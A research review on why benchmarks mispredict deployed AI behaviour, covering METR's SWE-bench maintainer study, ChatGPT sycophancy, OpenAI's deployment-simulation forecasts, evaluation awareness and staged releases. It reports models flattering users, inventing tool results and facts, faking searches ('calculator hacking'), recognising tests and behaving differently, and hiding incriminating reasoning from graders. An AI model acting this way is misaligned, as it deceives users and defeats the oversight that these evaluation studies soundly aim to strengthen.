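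The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so an agent with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the agents still scored 24 points lower with maintainers than with automated tests. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

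The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Before any adjustment, METR's averages imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and about 23% would have been merged. With only 47 human changes in the sample, the true merge rate for human changes could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, and METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty. Over that range, the adjusted gap would be about 15 to 29 percentage points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

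The maintainers' judgements also changed the order of the models. The next table gives each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it succeeds at half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

| Model | Time horizon by automated tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
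| Claude 4 Opus | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet comes first either way, but GPT-5 drops from second place to a tie for last. METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. These estimates are shaky because most tasks in the benchmark take a similar amount of time and METR had to extrapolate. METR found signs that the models were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the leading model at each date.

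The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting code that had passed its tests: poor quality, damage to other parts of the project, and failure to solve the problem at all. In an earlier and much smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two other projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's own staff reviewed 15 of the attempts and found none that a project could have merged unchanged. Of the four that had passed the tests, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or similar rules, and one didn't do what the task required. Even the rejected code might have saved time, since the staff estimated that fixing a passing attempt would take 26 minutes on average, compared with 1.3 hours for a person to do the average task from scratch.

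In both studies, the agents had one try and no feedback, whereas programmers normally revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable code. The maintainers also made hypothetical decisions about old problems, and in the 2026 study they were told to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

The two audits of SWE-bench Verified appear to disagree about how often tests reject valid solutions. METR had maintainers check changes that failed the automated tests, and they found a valid change in only one of 27 tasks. OpenAI's much higher figure came from tasks that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests should be common, and METR's 27 weren't a random sample either. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that programmers write tests to check one particular change, often after long discussion, rather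 than to define every acceptable solution. Such tests can easily be too strict about names and too lax about quality.

The newest model METR tested dates from 2025, so the 24-point difference may not apply to current models. Benchmark makers have also responded. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, says in *Introducing FrontierCode* that older benchmarks check only whether code works, not how good it is. FrontierCode grades both, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on its main part. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the benchmark's second version. A test that grades more of what maintainers care about should predict their decisions better, but Cognition would need to compare its scores with real merges to show this.

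### Medical predictions and medical advice

An older example is a conventional prediction model that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was sold by Epic, which makes software for patient records. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites it as a system that performed well in internal validation but missed 67% of sepsis cases in use.

In a 2021 study, Wong and colleagues checked the scores of Epic's sepsis model against 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Patients developed sepsis in about 7% of those stays. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. Mondal and Bhardwaj write that the model incorrectly alerted on 18% of patients, but the study's 18% includes correct alerts. About 12% of the alerts were correct, so false alarms affected roughly 16% of stays.

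Much of the difference in AUC seems to come from timing. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis. When they also counted scores from the three hours after onset, the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then doctors may already have ordered tests or antibiotics, and a model can pick up signs of their suspicion. Such an alert may look accurate in old records while giving doctors little new information. The study measured how well the scores predicted sepsis. It had no control group of patients treated without the model, so it couldn't show whether the alerts helped or harmed anyone.

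Korom and colleagues (2025) compared clinicians with and without access to a language model across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. The model reviewed clinicians' notes during visits and warned of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with access. Patients' own reports of how they felt afterwards did not differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, took part in the study.

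An exam score could not have supplied those percentages, because they depend on how often clinicians read the warnings and acted on them, which they did more often after the clinics coached them. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), a randomised experiment from Oxford, measured how much people can change a result. Language models given written descriptions of medical cases named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. When members of the public acted out the same cases and consulted the same models, they named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group using whatever sources they liked. Participants left out details, or didn't pick the right condition when the model mentioned it. They were volunteers with invented symptoms, so the experiment is better evidence of why exam scores mislead than of how often real patients make these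 mistakes.

### Faults that reached chatbot users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its offline evaluations had generally looked good, and A/B tests suggested the small number of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

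OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so its benchmark didn't cover it. The A/B test had a proper control group but still wrongly favoured the update, since people often like flattery. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. User approval therefore contributed to both the problem and the case for release. OpenAI didn't publish the rates of sycophantic replies before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was.

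In August and September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company traced this to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the models. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations, affecting 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

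Anthropic's evaluations didn't capture the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The effect on the overall failure rate may also have been too small to detect. If the misdirected requests had failed 10 percentage points more often than usual (an invented figure), a bug affecting 0.8% of requests would have raised the overall rate by only 0.08 points. No ordinary benchmark run would detect that, but a user whose requests kept going to the wrong server would notice. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. The benchmark questions may have been good, since the fault lay in the infrastructure between the model and its users.

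*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) describes how chatbots adapt to the person using them, so even without bugs, the same question can get markedly different replies in a test without any history, in one user's session and in another's. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) explains that a benchmark gives two models the same prompts, but in use each model's replies influence what people ask next. If a shop's new chatbot asks for the product's model number straight away, customers may never send the confused second message that the old chatbot had to handle.

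Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, a review by over 100 experts, use the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-release tests to reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be after release. They add that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. None of these incidents involved this cause of the gap. Realistic questions alone would not solve the problem if a model can still recognise the test by other signs.

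### Which cases become public

Post-mortems overrepresent benchmark failures. OpenAI and Anthropic had to explain problems that millions of users might have noticed, but no company publishes an account of an update that passed its tests and then behaved as expected. Mondal and Bhardwaj gathered 28 cases to argue that benchmark success often fails to produce real-world benefit. Their collection is good evidence that this happens in many fields, but it can't show how often because it has no matching count of successes.

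Academic and company papers have the opposite bias. *Economic Recommender Systems* (2023) reviews systems that recommend products with profit in mind, and every study in it that tested a system on users reported gains, probably because companies write papers about the systems that worked. *Applying deep learning to Airbnb search* (2019) shows offline scores and bookings rising together over several generations of models, but it also reports that unsuccessful attempts outnumbered successes. A chart of released models doesn't show how many others improved offline and then failed in a trial.

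The systematic comparisons are less exposed to both biases because they include many models that nobody would have written about individually. Their results differ, with Booking.com finding a correlation near zero and Amazon finding 97% agreement. They also come from companies that chose to publish.

### What separates the good forecasts from the bad

Amazon's offline and online tests both counted purchases. In most of the other cases, the offline score didn't measure what the people affected cared about. Booking.com scored predictions but wanted bookings, SWE-bench Verified checked whether code ran correctly but maintainers also had to maintain it, and ChatGPT's users approved of replies that were bad for them.

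The earlier formula for the gap between benchmark and production leaves this out because it assumes that both settings define an error in the same way. METR's maintainers and the automated tests judged the same code, written for the same tasks, so the whole 24-point gap came from different definitions of success. Reweighting the tasks or adding more of them would not have closed it.

Small differences between models were also much harder to forecast than large ones, and Booking.com and GitHub were comparing serious candidates for the same job. Several of the faults arose outside the model, when a website was slow, a request was misdirected or a clinician ignored a warning. A test that runs the model by itself cannot detect these faults, however realistic its questions are.

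## Forecasting failures by replaying real conversations

A company that already runs a chatbot has a large supply of realistic test questions in its users' conversations. In deployment simulation, developers take the openings of past conversations, have a new model write the next reply, and use its mistakes to forecast how it will behave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested this method at OpenAI on four releases of the model behind ChatGPT. The researchers compared its forecasts with what happened after release and with forecasts from one of the company's existing safety tests. That test also consists of real users' messages, but OpenAI picked them because they had caused failures. The study is therefore probably the most direct published comparison between selected cases and a representative sample.

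### How a replay works

Suppose a customer of the router shop writes that the connection keeps dropping. The chatbot suggests a restart, and the customer answers that this didn't help. To test a new chatbot, the shop keeps the conversation up to that last message, deletes everything after it, and has the new chatbot reply instead. OpenAI's version has five steps:

1. Draw users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message.
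2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close to production as possible.
3. Run an automatic audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any such kinds to the list, fix a grading model's instructions for each kind, and count how often each one occurs. The resulting rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

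Because the sample is random, it contains each kind of conversation in roughly the same proportion as production, so developers don't have to sort or reweight the inputs. But the conversations don't come with labels, so a grading model has to judge every reply.

Each replay covers a single reply, so the shop would learn how the new chatbot answers the complaint, but not what the customer would write next. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

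### Two samples of the same traffic

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study left out business customers, employees, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results apply best to ordinary consumer chat.

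The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved producing content that OpenAI forbids, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search.

OpenAI uses its existing test, Challenging Prompts, for launch decisions and for system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company built the test around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and the error rates don't represent average traffic. GPT-5.4 gave harassing replies to 21.0% of the relevant Challenging Prompts but in only 0.063% of production replies, a difference of more than 300 times. For hateful content, the two rates differed by a factor of about 150. For help with non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 had a 0.0% failure rate on the test but failed 11 times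 in every 100,000 production replies.

No single factor could convert scores on the selected prompts into production rates, so Williams and colleagues fitted a separate line for each kind of content, relating the three earlier models' test scores to their production rates on a logarithmic scale. This is a fair test of the selected prompts, although three points are very few for fitting a line.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's announcement, describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered. The full account is a little more complicated. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The outcomes therefore couldn't have influenced the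 forecasts, but the team didn't finish them before release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective. (Williams and colleagues published the paper in June and corrected its wording in July without changing the results.)

### Which failures became more common

The study gives clearer evidence on whether a failure will become more or less common than on the other three claims a test may support. Both methods covered nine kinds of forbidden content across three model changes, for a total of 27 cases.

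| Change in the production rate | Cases | Replay predicted the direction | Challenging Prompts predicted the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

Three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts missed involved extremist content. Every model scored 0.0% on those prompts, so the test couldn't detect any change. In production, the rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then to 0.8 and 4.6. Without these three ties, the replay still leads, but only by nine correct out of ten to seven. Counting the ties as misses seems fair, since a team relying on the test would have had no warning, but they happened because the test had become too easy rather than because it predicted the wrong direction.

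The two methods differed in five of the 13 cases with large changes, and the replay did better in all five. If the methods were equally good, a split that one-sided would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The cases also aren't independent, because they come from only three releases.

Excluding extremism, Challenging Prompts scores worsened in every category with GPT-5.1 and improved in every category with GPT-5.2, while production rates rose in some categories and fell in others each time. This suggests that the selected prompts mostly measured a model's general caution. The replay forecasts for GPT-5.1 were mixed, as the production rates were, but those for GPT-5.2 predicted improvement in every category, like the Challenging Prompts scores. Both methods therefore missed a rise in forbidden sexual content with GPT-5.2, from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

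The figure of 12 out of 13 overstates how much a team could have trusted a forecast before release, because the team wouldn't have known which changes would turn out to be large. It would have known only how large a change the replay predicted. Judging by the published rates, the replay predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 cases, and the direction was right in 10 of those 12.

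### How often they occurred

OpenAI reports that the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, which means predicting 15 or 6.7 failures where 10 occur. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

These numbers are less impressive than they look, because some failures are always much more common than others. For example, GPT-5.4 presented invented facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same failure rates as GPT-5.2 would also have worked well. Based on the published rates, that assumption also has a typical error of about 1.5, and its correlation is 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the replay forecasts of GPT-5.4.

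The team's formal test also found no advantage over the old rates. If a forecast gives a failure the probability $p$, and $K$ of $N$ replies later contain it, the forecast's score is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

The replay scored better (lower) than the old rate on 11 of the 20 kinds of failure but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). A few kinds dominated that average, because errors on common failures add the most to the score.

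| Kind of failure (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated or invented tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |

False reports about tools more than tripled, and the replay forecast the new rate almost exactly, which would have been impossible from the old rate alone. But its forecast for invented facts was far too low, and without this category the replay would have been ahead on average. The result is therefore better read as a lack of evidence that the replay has an advantage than as evidence that the methods are equally good.

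The replay did best when failure rates changed substantially, which is when a forecast is most needed. Its estimate was closer to the new rate than the old rate was for eight of the 11 failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine whose rates changed less. This is expected, because the old rate is a good forecast when little changes but can't predict a change.

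The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. A team comparing the forecast with GPT-5.2's rate would have expected this behaviour to fall by about 85%, but it more than tripled.

Calculator hacking also provides the best evidence that replays can reveal new kinds of failure. It first appeared with GPT-5.1. When Williams and colleagues later ran their automatic audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment, the audit detected it, although nobody had put it on a list. A fixed set of labelled cases can't detect a failure that nobody has listed. But this was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT over these releases, so the audit's success rests on a single case of a fairly common behaviour.

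Compared with Challenging Prompts, the replay gave better rate forecasts for six of nine kinds of content (p = 0.047). The advantage had looked stronger in the blinded analysis, at eight of nine (p = 0.006). Williams and colleagues then found that they had miscalculated the forecasts from Challenging Prompts, and correcting them made them more accurate. Because they made this correction after seeing the outcomes, they don't treat the final result as confirmatory. They also found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for invented facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the old rates look like worse forecasts. Both corrections weakened the evidence for their own method, which is a reason to trust their reporting.

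The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low in eight of 11 categories of forbidden content. A team deciding whether a model is safe to release would presumably rather overestimate failures than underestimate them.

### Where the errors came from

A replay can go wrong because users' conversations have changed since the old model's time, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. After release, developers can separate the two. Let $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ be the failure rate when GPT-5.4 replies to openings from GPT-5.2's conversations, $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ the rate when it replies to openings from its own, and $r(5.4)$ its actual rate in production. Then

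$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{older openings}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{replay conditions}}$$

If older openings halve the measured rate and the replay conditions double it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is right by luck. Williams and colleagues found some cancellation of this kind, and also found that the replay conditions caused most of the largest errors. With perfect replay conditions, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

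They suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replies and the software that serves ChatGPT's users, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because software is easier to fix than human behaviour is to predict, but the study includes no new ChatGPT forecasts to show how much the fix helped.

The traffic also varied over time. For a typical kind of failure, the rate changed more while one model was in service than from one model to the next, though the largest changes happened between models. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions during these periods, so users may not have caused all of this variation. Williams and colleagues drew conversation openings from long periods and now think the most recent conversations would have been a better source.

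### Replaying work that uses tools

Conversations are relatively easy to replay because everything the model needs is in the text. A coding agent's tasks are harder to replay because the agent reads files, runs programs and contacts other services, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. Rebuilding the exact state of all those systems is often impractical, and running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

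Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model could consult the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model one real and one simulated ending of the same task and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the stand-in had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But GPT-5.4 was both the judge and the stand-in, so it may have overlooked flaws typical of its own writing.

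In a more relevant check, replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 produced rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. The replay also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more in most categories, but Williams and colleagues don't report GPT-5.5's actual rates, so this forecast remains unchecked. OpenAI later replayed more than 54,000 Codex tasks, and GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation among the company's current methods.

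### Whether a model can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It could make any safety test misleading if the model behaves differently when it expects that nobody will be harmed or that it is being graded. Williams and colleagues gave complete records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each record came from real use or a test.

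| Source of the records | Classified as a test |
|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% |
| Traditional tests, by group | 98.9–100% |

The detector seems to have relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". It classified every SWE-bench task as a test, even though those tasks come from real software projects. Most of the real conversations it misclassified came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

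The detector had been told to look for signs of a test, but a model at work may never consider whether it is being tested. Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which is a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They found none in the SWE-bench runs but found them in 26.8% of runs on a group of 15 tests for scheming. Nearly all of those came from one test, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 runs, and eight of the tests produced none. So a model may be able to recognise almost every test and still rarely mention it.

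A model may also recognise a test without behaving differently. To find out whether awareness changes behaviour, researchers have to change the awareness and keep the task the same. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one such experiment, in which researchers suppressed internal features of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then said less often that it was being tested and misbehaved more, which suggests that awareness had been improving its test results. However, suppressing those features may have had other effects too.

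Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling an agent it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was measuring changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in production. Awareness of a test therefore doesn't always make a model look safer than it is.

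The near-100% figures therefore show that the traditional tests are easy to recognise. They don't show that the tests' results are wrong, but they do make good results harder to interpret. For example, GPT-6 Astra often recognised tests run by the evaluation group Apollo Research. Apollo, quoted by the AI news site Transformer, concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of either alignment or misalignment.

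Simulated deployment avoids the most obvious clues, but the comparison above was an easy case because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations from its own deployment. A new model has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might detect the difference in style.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Few outsiders can obtain a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the replay with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats published. Three newer models each rewrote the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

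Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. This is better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old, but a weak basis for choosing between similar models.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives more detail on where WildChat works. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat openings about as often as it had in production, although the models in the original conversations had not behaved that way. Old prompts can evidently expose a new model's own faults. The forecasts were much worse for six kinds of failure connected with tools and longer tasks, with an average error factor about 37 times as large as for the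 rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting, so they give a model few chances to misreport a long piece of work.

Outsiders also can't read the private reasoning of most commercial models. In the main study, the average error for dishonesty and similar failures was a factor of 3.1 when the graders couldn't see this reasoning and 2.5 when they could, a difference that could be due to chance.

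Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare models from four companies, and their result supports synthetic tests, at least for ranking models. They ranked models by how often GPT-5.4 found anything wrong with their replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. For 11 of the models, they could compare this ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 out of 55 pairs of models, even though Petri's conversations are nothing like ordinary use.

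It is unclear why the two methods agree. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs serious misbehaviour, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults such as poor judgement about when to refuse. Sheahan and Carroll leave both possibilities open. The models also came out at different times, and both methods show a similar trend across release dates, so the agreement may not extend to close competitors.

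### What a replay can miss

The same graders label replies before and after release, so a forecast can match the outcome even if both are wrong. If the graders miss half of all harassing replies each time, the forecast and measured rates will agree at half the true rate. The comparison tests only whether the replay predicts the graders' later labels.

Some of the labels also depend on the model's written reasoning, because a grader can't easily tell an invented fact from an honest mistake by reading the reply alone. Labels that depend on this reasoning may become less reliable. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If the graders in the Codex replay relied on that reasoning, some of Astra's improvement could come from failures that had become harder to detect.

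Old conversations also reflect what people thought the old model could do. If the router shop's new chatbot can log in to a customer's router and change its settings, last month's conversations will contain no requests for this, and a replay can't show how often the chatbot would change the wrong setting. New tools, world events and seasonal habits can also change what people ask for. Williams and colleagues therefore present their results as evidence about the modest changes between GPT-5 releases, not about a sudden jump in abilities.

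Developers cannot detect very rare failures this way unless they replay far more traffic. OpenAI puts the practical limit in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. The search for new kinds of failure was less sensitive. An audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found none, which supports the claim that no new kind occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies. This claim assumes that the audit detects every kind with at least ten examples in the sample, which nobody has tested except for calculator hacking.

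Developers still need selected or constructed cases for such failures, and these cases can also help make a model safer. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks because of incidents, then turned the observed failures into tests. It found that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in production.

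## What staged deployment can measure and how it works with a benchmark

Staged deployment means releasing a model in steps and checking it at each one. Suppose the router shop's chatbot handles 2,000 conversations a day (another invented number). The shop could take its newer chatbot through four stages.

| Stage | What the shop can observe | What it cannot observe | Who bears the risk | When to stop or roll back |
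|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Replies, speed and crashes on today's messages | How customers react | Nobody receives a worse answer | Before release, if replies are clearly worse |
| Canary release | Crashes and large rises in failures | Small rises and rare failures | About 5% of customers | Automatically, as soon as a large rise is clear |
| Randomised comparison | Moderate changes in failures, returns and repeat contacts | Rare failures and slow changes | Half of customers | When harm exceeds a limit set in advance |
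| Full release with monitoring | New kinds of failure and gradual change | What the old chatbot would have done | Everyone | After a severe failure, or when a rate passes its limit |

Most of the published evidence on these stages comes from hospitals and software companies, not from chatbots.

### Answers that nobody sees

In a shadow run, the shop sends every incoming message to both the current chatbot and the newer one. Customers see only the current chatbot's replies, and the shop stores the newer one's. This resembles deployment simulation, but the messages are new and the model runs on the servers it will use after release. A shadow run can therefore reveal slow replies, missing data or misdirected requests that a replay on separate software might not.

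Hospitals call this a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one in Toronto, of a model that used ultrasound images to predict whether a child's swollen kidney would need surgery. The model had an AUC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. Its AUC was 0.50 on new patients in late 2020, no better than guessing, and it classed all 523 kidneys as obstructed.

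The new patients were younger, and more of them had obstructed right kidneys, so the team gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney. That raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause of the low AUC was the image format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and converting the new images to JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.85.

The original test set could not have exposed this fault, because its images had the same format as the training images. The doctors never saw the predictions, so the fault affected no one's treatment. The team had used the first trial's patients to repair the model, so it needed new patients to test the repaired version. In a second silent trial, on 711 kidneys, the AUC was 0.91. The model detected 97% of the obstructed kidneys but raised false alarms on 46% of the others.

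It is hard to say how often silent trials catch problems like this. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 891 articles from 2015 to 2025, and 75 met its criteria. Most reported technical measures such as AUC, and far fewer checked the model's outputs against what was actually wrong with the patients. There are no formal guidelines, but Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* describes a project to write some.

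A silent trial also can't show what people would do with the output. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that such a trial cannot directly establish whether a system reduces pathologists' workload. Similarly, if the shop's newer chatbot asks for a model number, the customer never sees the question, and the customer's next message responds to the old chatbot. The shop must also prevent the hidden chatbot from acting, or a customer might get two refunds.

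Withholding output also raises an ethical problem. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that silent deployment complicates informed consent, because patients may miss warnings that could have helped them. A team should decide beforehand what it will do if the system detects a real danger while its output is hidden.

### An output checker with nothing to report

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes the staged deployment of a program that checks the output of another AI system. That system writes regular digests for its user and had sometimes turned internal errors into convincing text. Once it based an analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis" on captured error pages. The checker applies five fixed rules to the text. If the text triggers one, a language model reviews it and must quote its evidence.

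Wu had records of 24 past incidents, but 16 of them had left nothing in the text for a checker to find. In offline tests, the rules caught all six known failures, raised no false alarms on four sound texts and missed all four failures of new kinds. Wu also switched off the rule used to catch each known failure. Each time, the checker missed the failure, so the rule was needed to catch it.

Before reading the shadow results, Wu set three conditions for the checker to go live. Any recurring false alarm had to be fixed, the checker needed either a confirmed catch or a clean record, and it had to cost almost nothing on quiet days. In its first shadow run, the checker raised a false alarm about star ratings that roughly ten sources had good reason to repeat. Wu corrected the rule that day, and the checker raised no alarms over the next 26 days. It then went live and raised none in the 12 days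 observed.

Wu reports the live precision as undefined instead of 100%, as the rules set in advance required. This is right because 12 days without an alarm are compatible with a true alarm rate of up to 22% of days. The checker may also have raised no alarms because it missed failures, not because there were none. Under the conditions set for the shadow run, a clean record could substitute for catching a failure, so the run showed that the checker raised no alarms but not that it worked. The pre-registration was slightly looser than the paper's summary suggests. Wu says the analysis rules were frozen before the live period but dates them to 31 July, which was five days after the checker's first live day, though still before anyone analysed the live data.

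The switch between modes may offer the most useful lesson for other teams. While preparing to go live, Wu discovered that the mode setting never reached the checker, which would have stayed in shadow mode indefinitely. After that was fixed, the checker's verdicts still arrived too late to affect any scores, and it took a day to notice. A shadow run can't reveal such faults because it doesn't use the parts that act on a verdict. The shop should therefore test its release and rollback switches separately from the shadow run.

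### Releasing to a few users first

A canary release gives the new version to a small, random share of users and compares them with users of the old one. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a new version fails on 20% of requests but handles only 5% of traffic, so the overall error rate rises by one percentage point. The small share of traffic limits the damage but also makes the fault easy to miss in the overall rate, so engineers need separate figures for each version.

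Staged deployments also need a fair comparison. Google warns against comparing results before and after a change, because results can differ between a weekend and a Monday even if the software stays the same. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide for users of a release tool, recommends starting a fresh copy of the old version at the same time as the new version, giving both the same amount and type of traffic, and comparing the two.

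How small a rise can a canary detect? Let $p_1$ be the old failure rate and $p_2$ the new one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary 5% significance test, each group needs about

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

conversations. A rise from 1% to 5% takes about 280 per group. The shop's canary handles 100 conversations a day, so it would need three days. A rise from 1.0% to 1.5% takes about 7,700 per group, or 11 weeks. Canary releases are therefore good at catching disasters and poor at measuring modest changes.

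Google Cloud's *Canary analysis* reports the navigation app Waze's own estimate that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. The estimate is for ordinary software, whose failures are usually easier to detect automatically than a chatbot's false statement about a warranty.

### Checking the results continuously

Engineers check the results of a staged deployment as they arrive, so that they don't have to wait days to stop an obviously broken release. With an ordinary statistical test, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, demonstrated this at Netflix with 100 simulated comparisons of two identical versions. They tested after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per group. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57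 of the 100 simulations.

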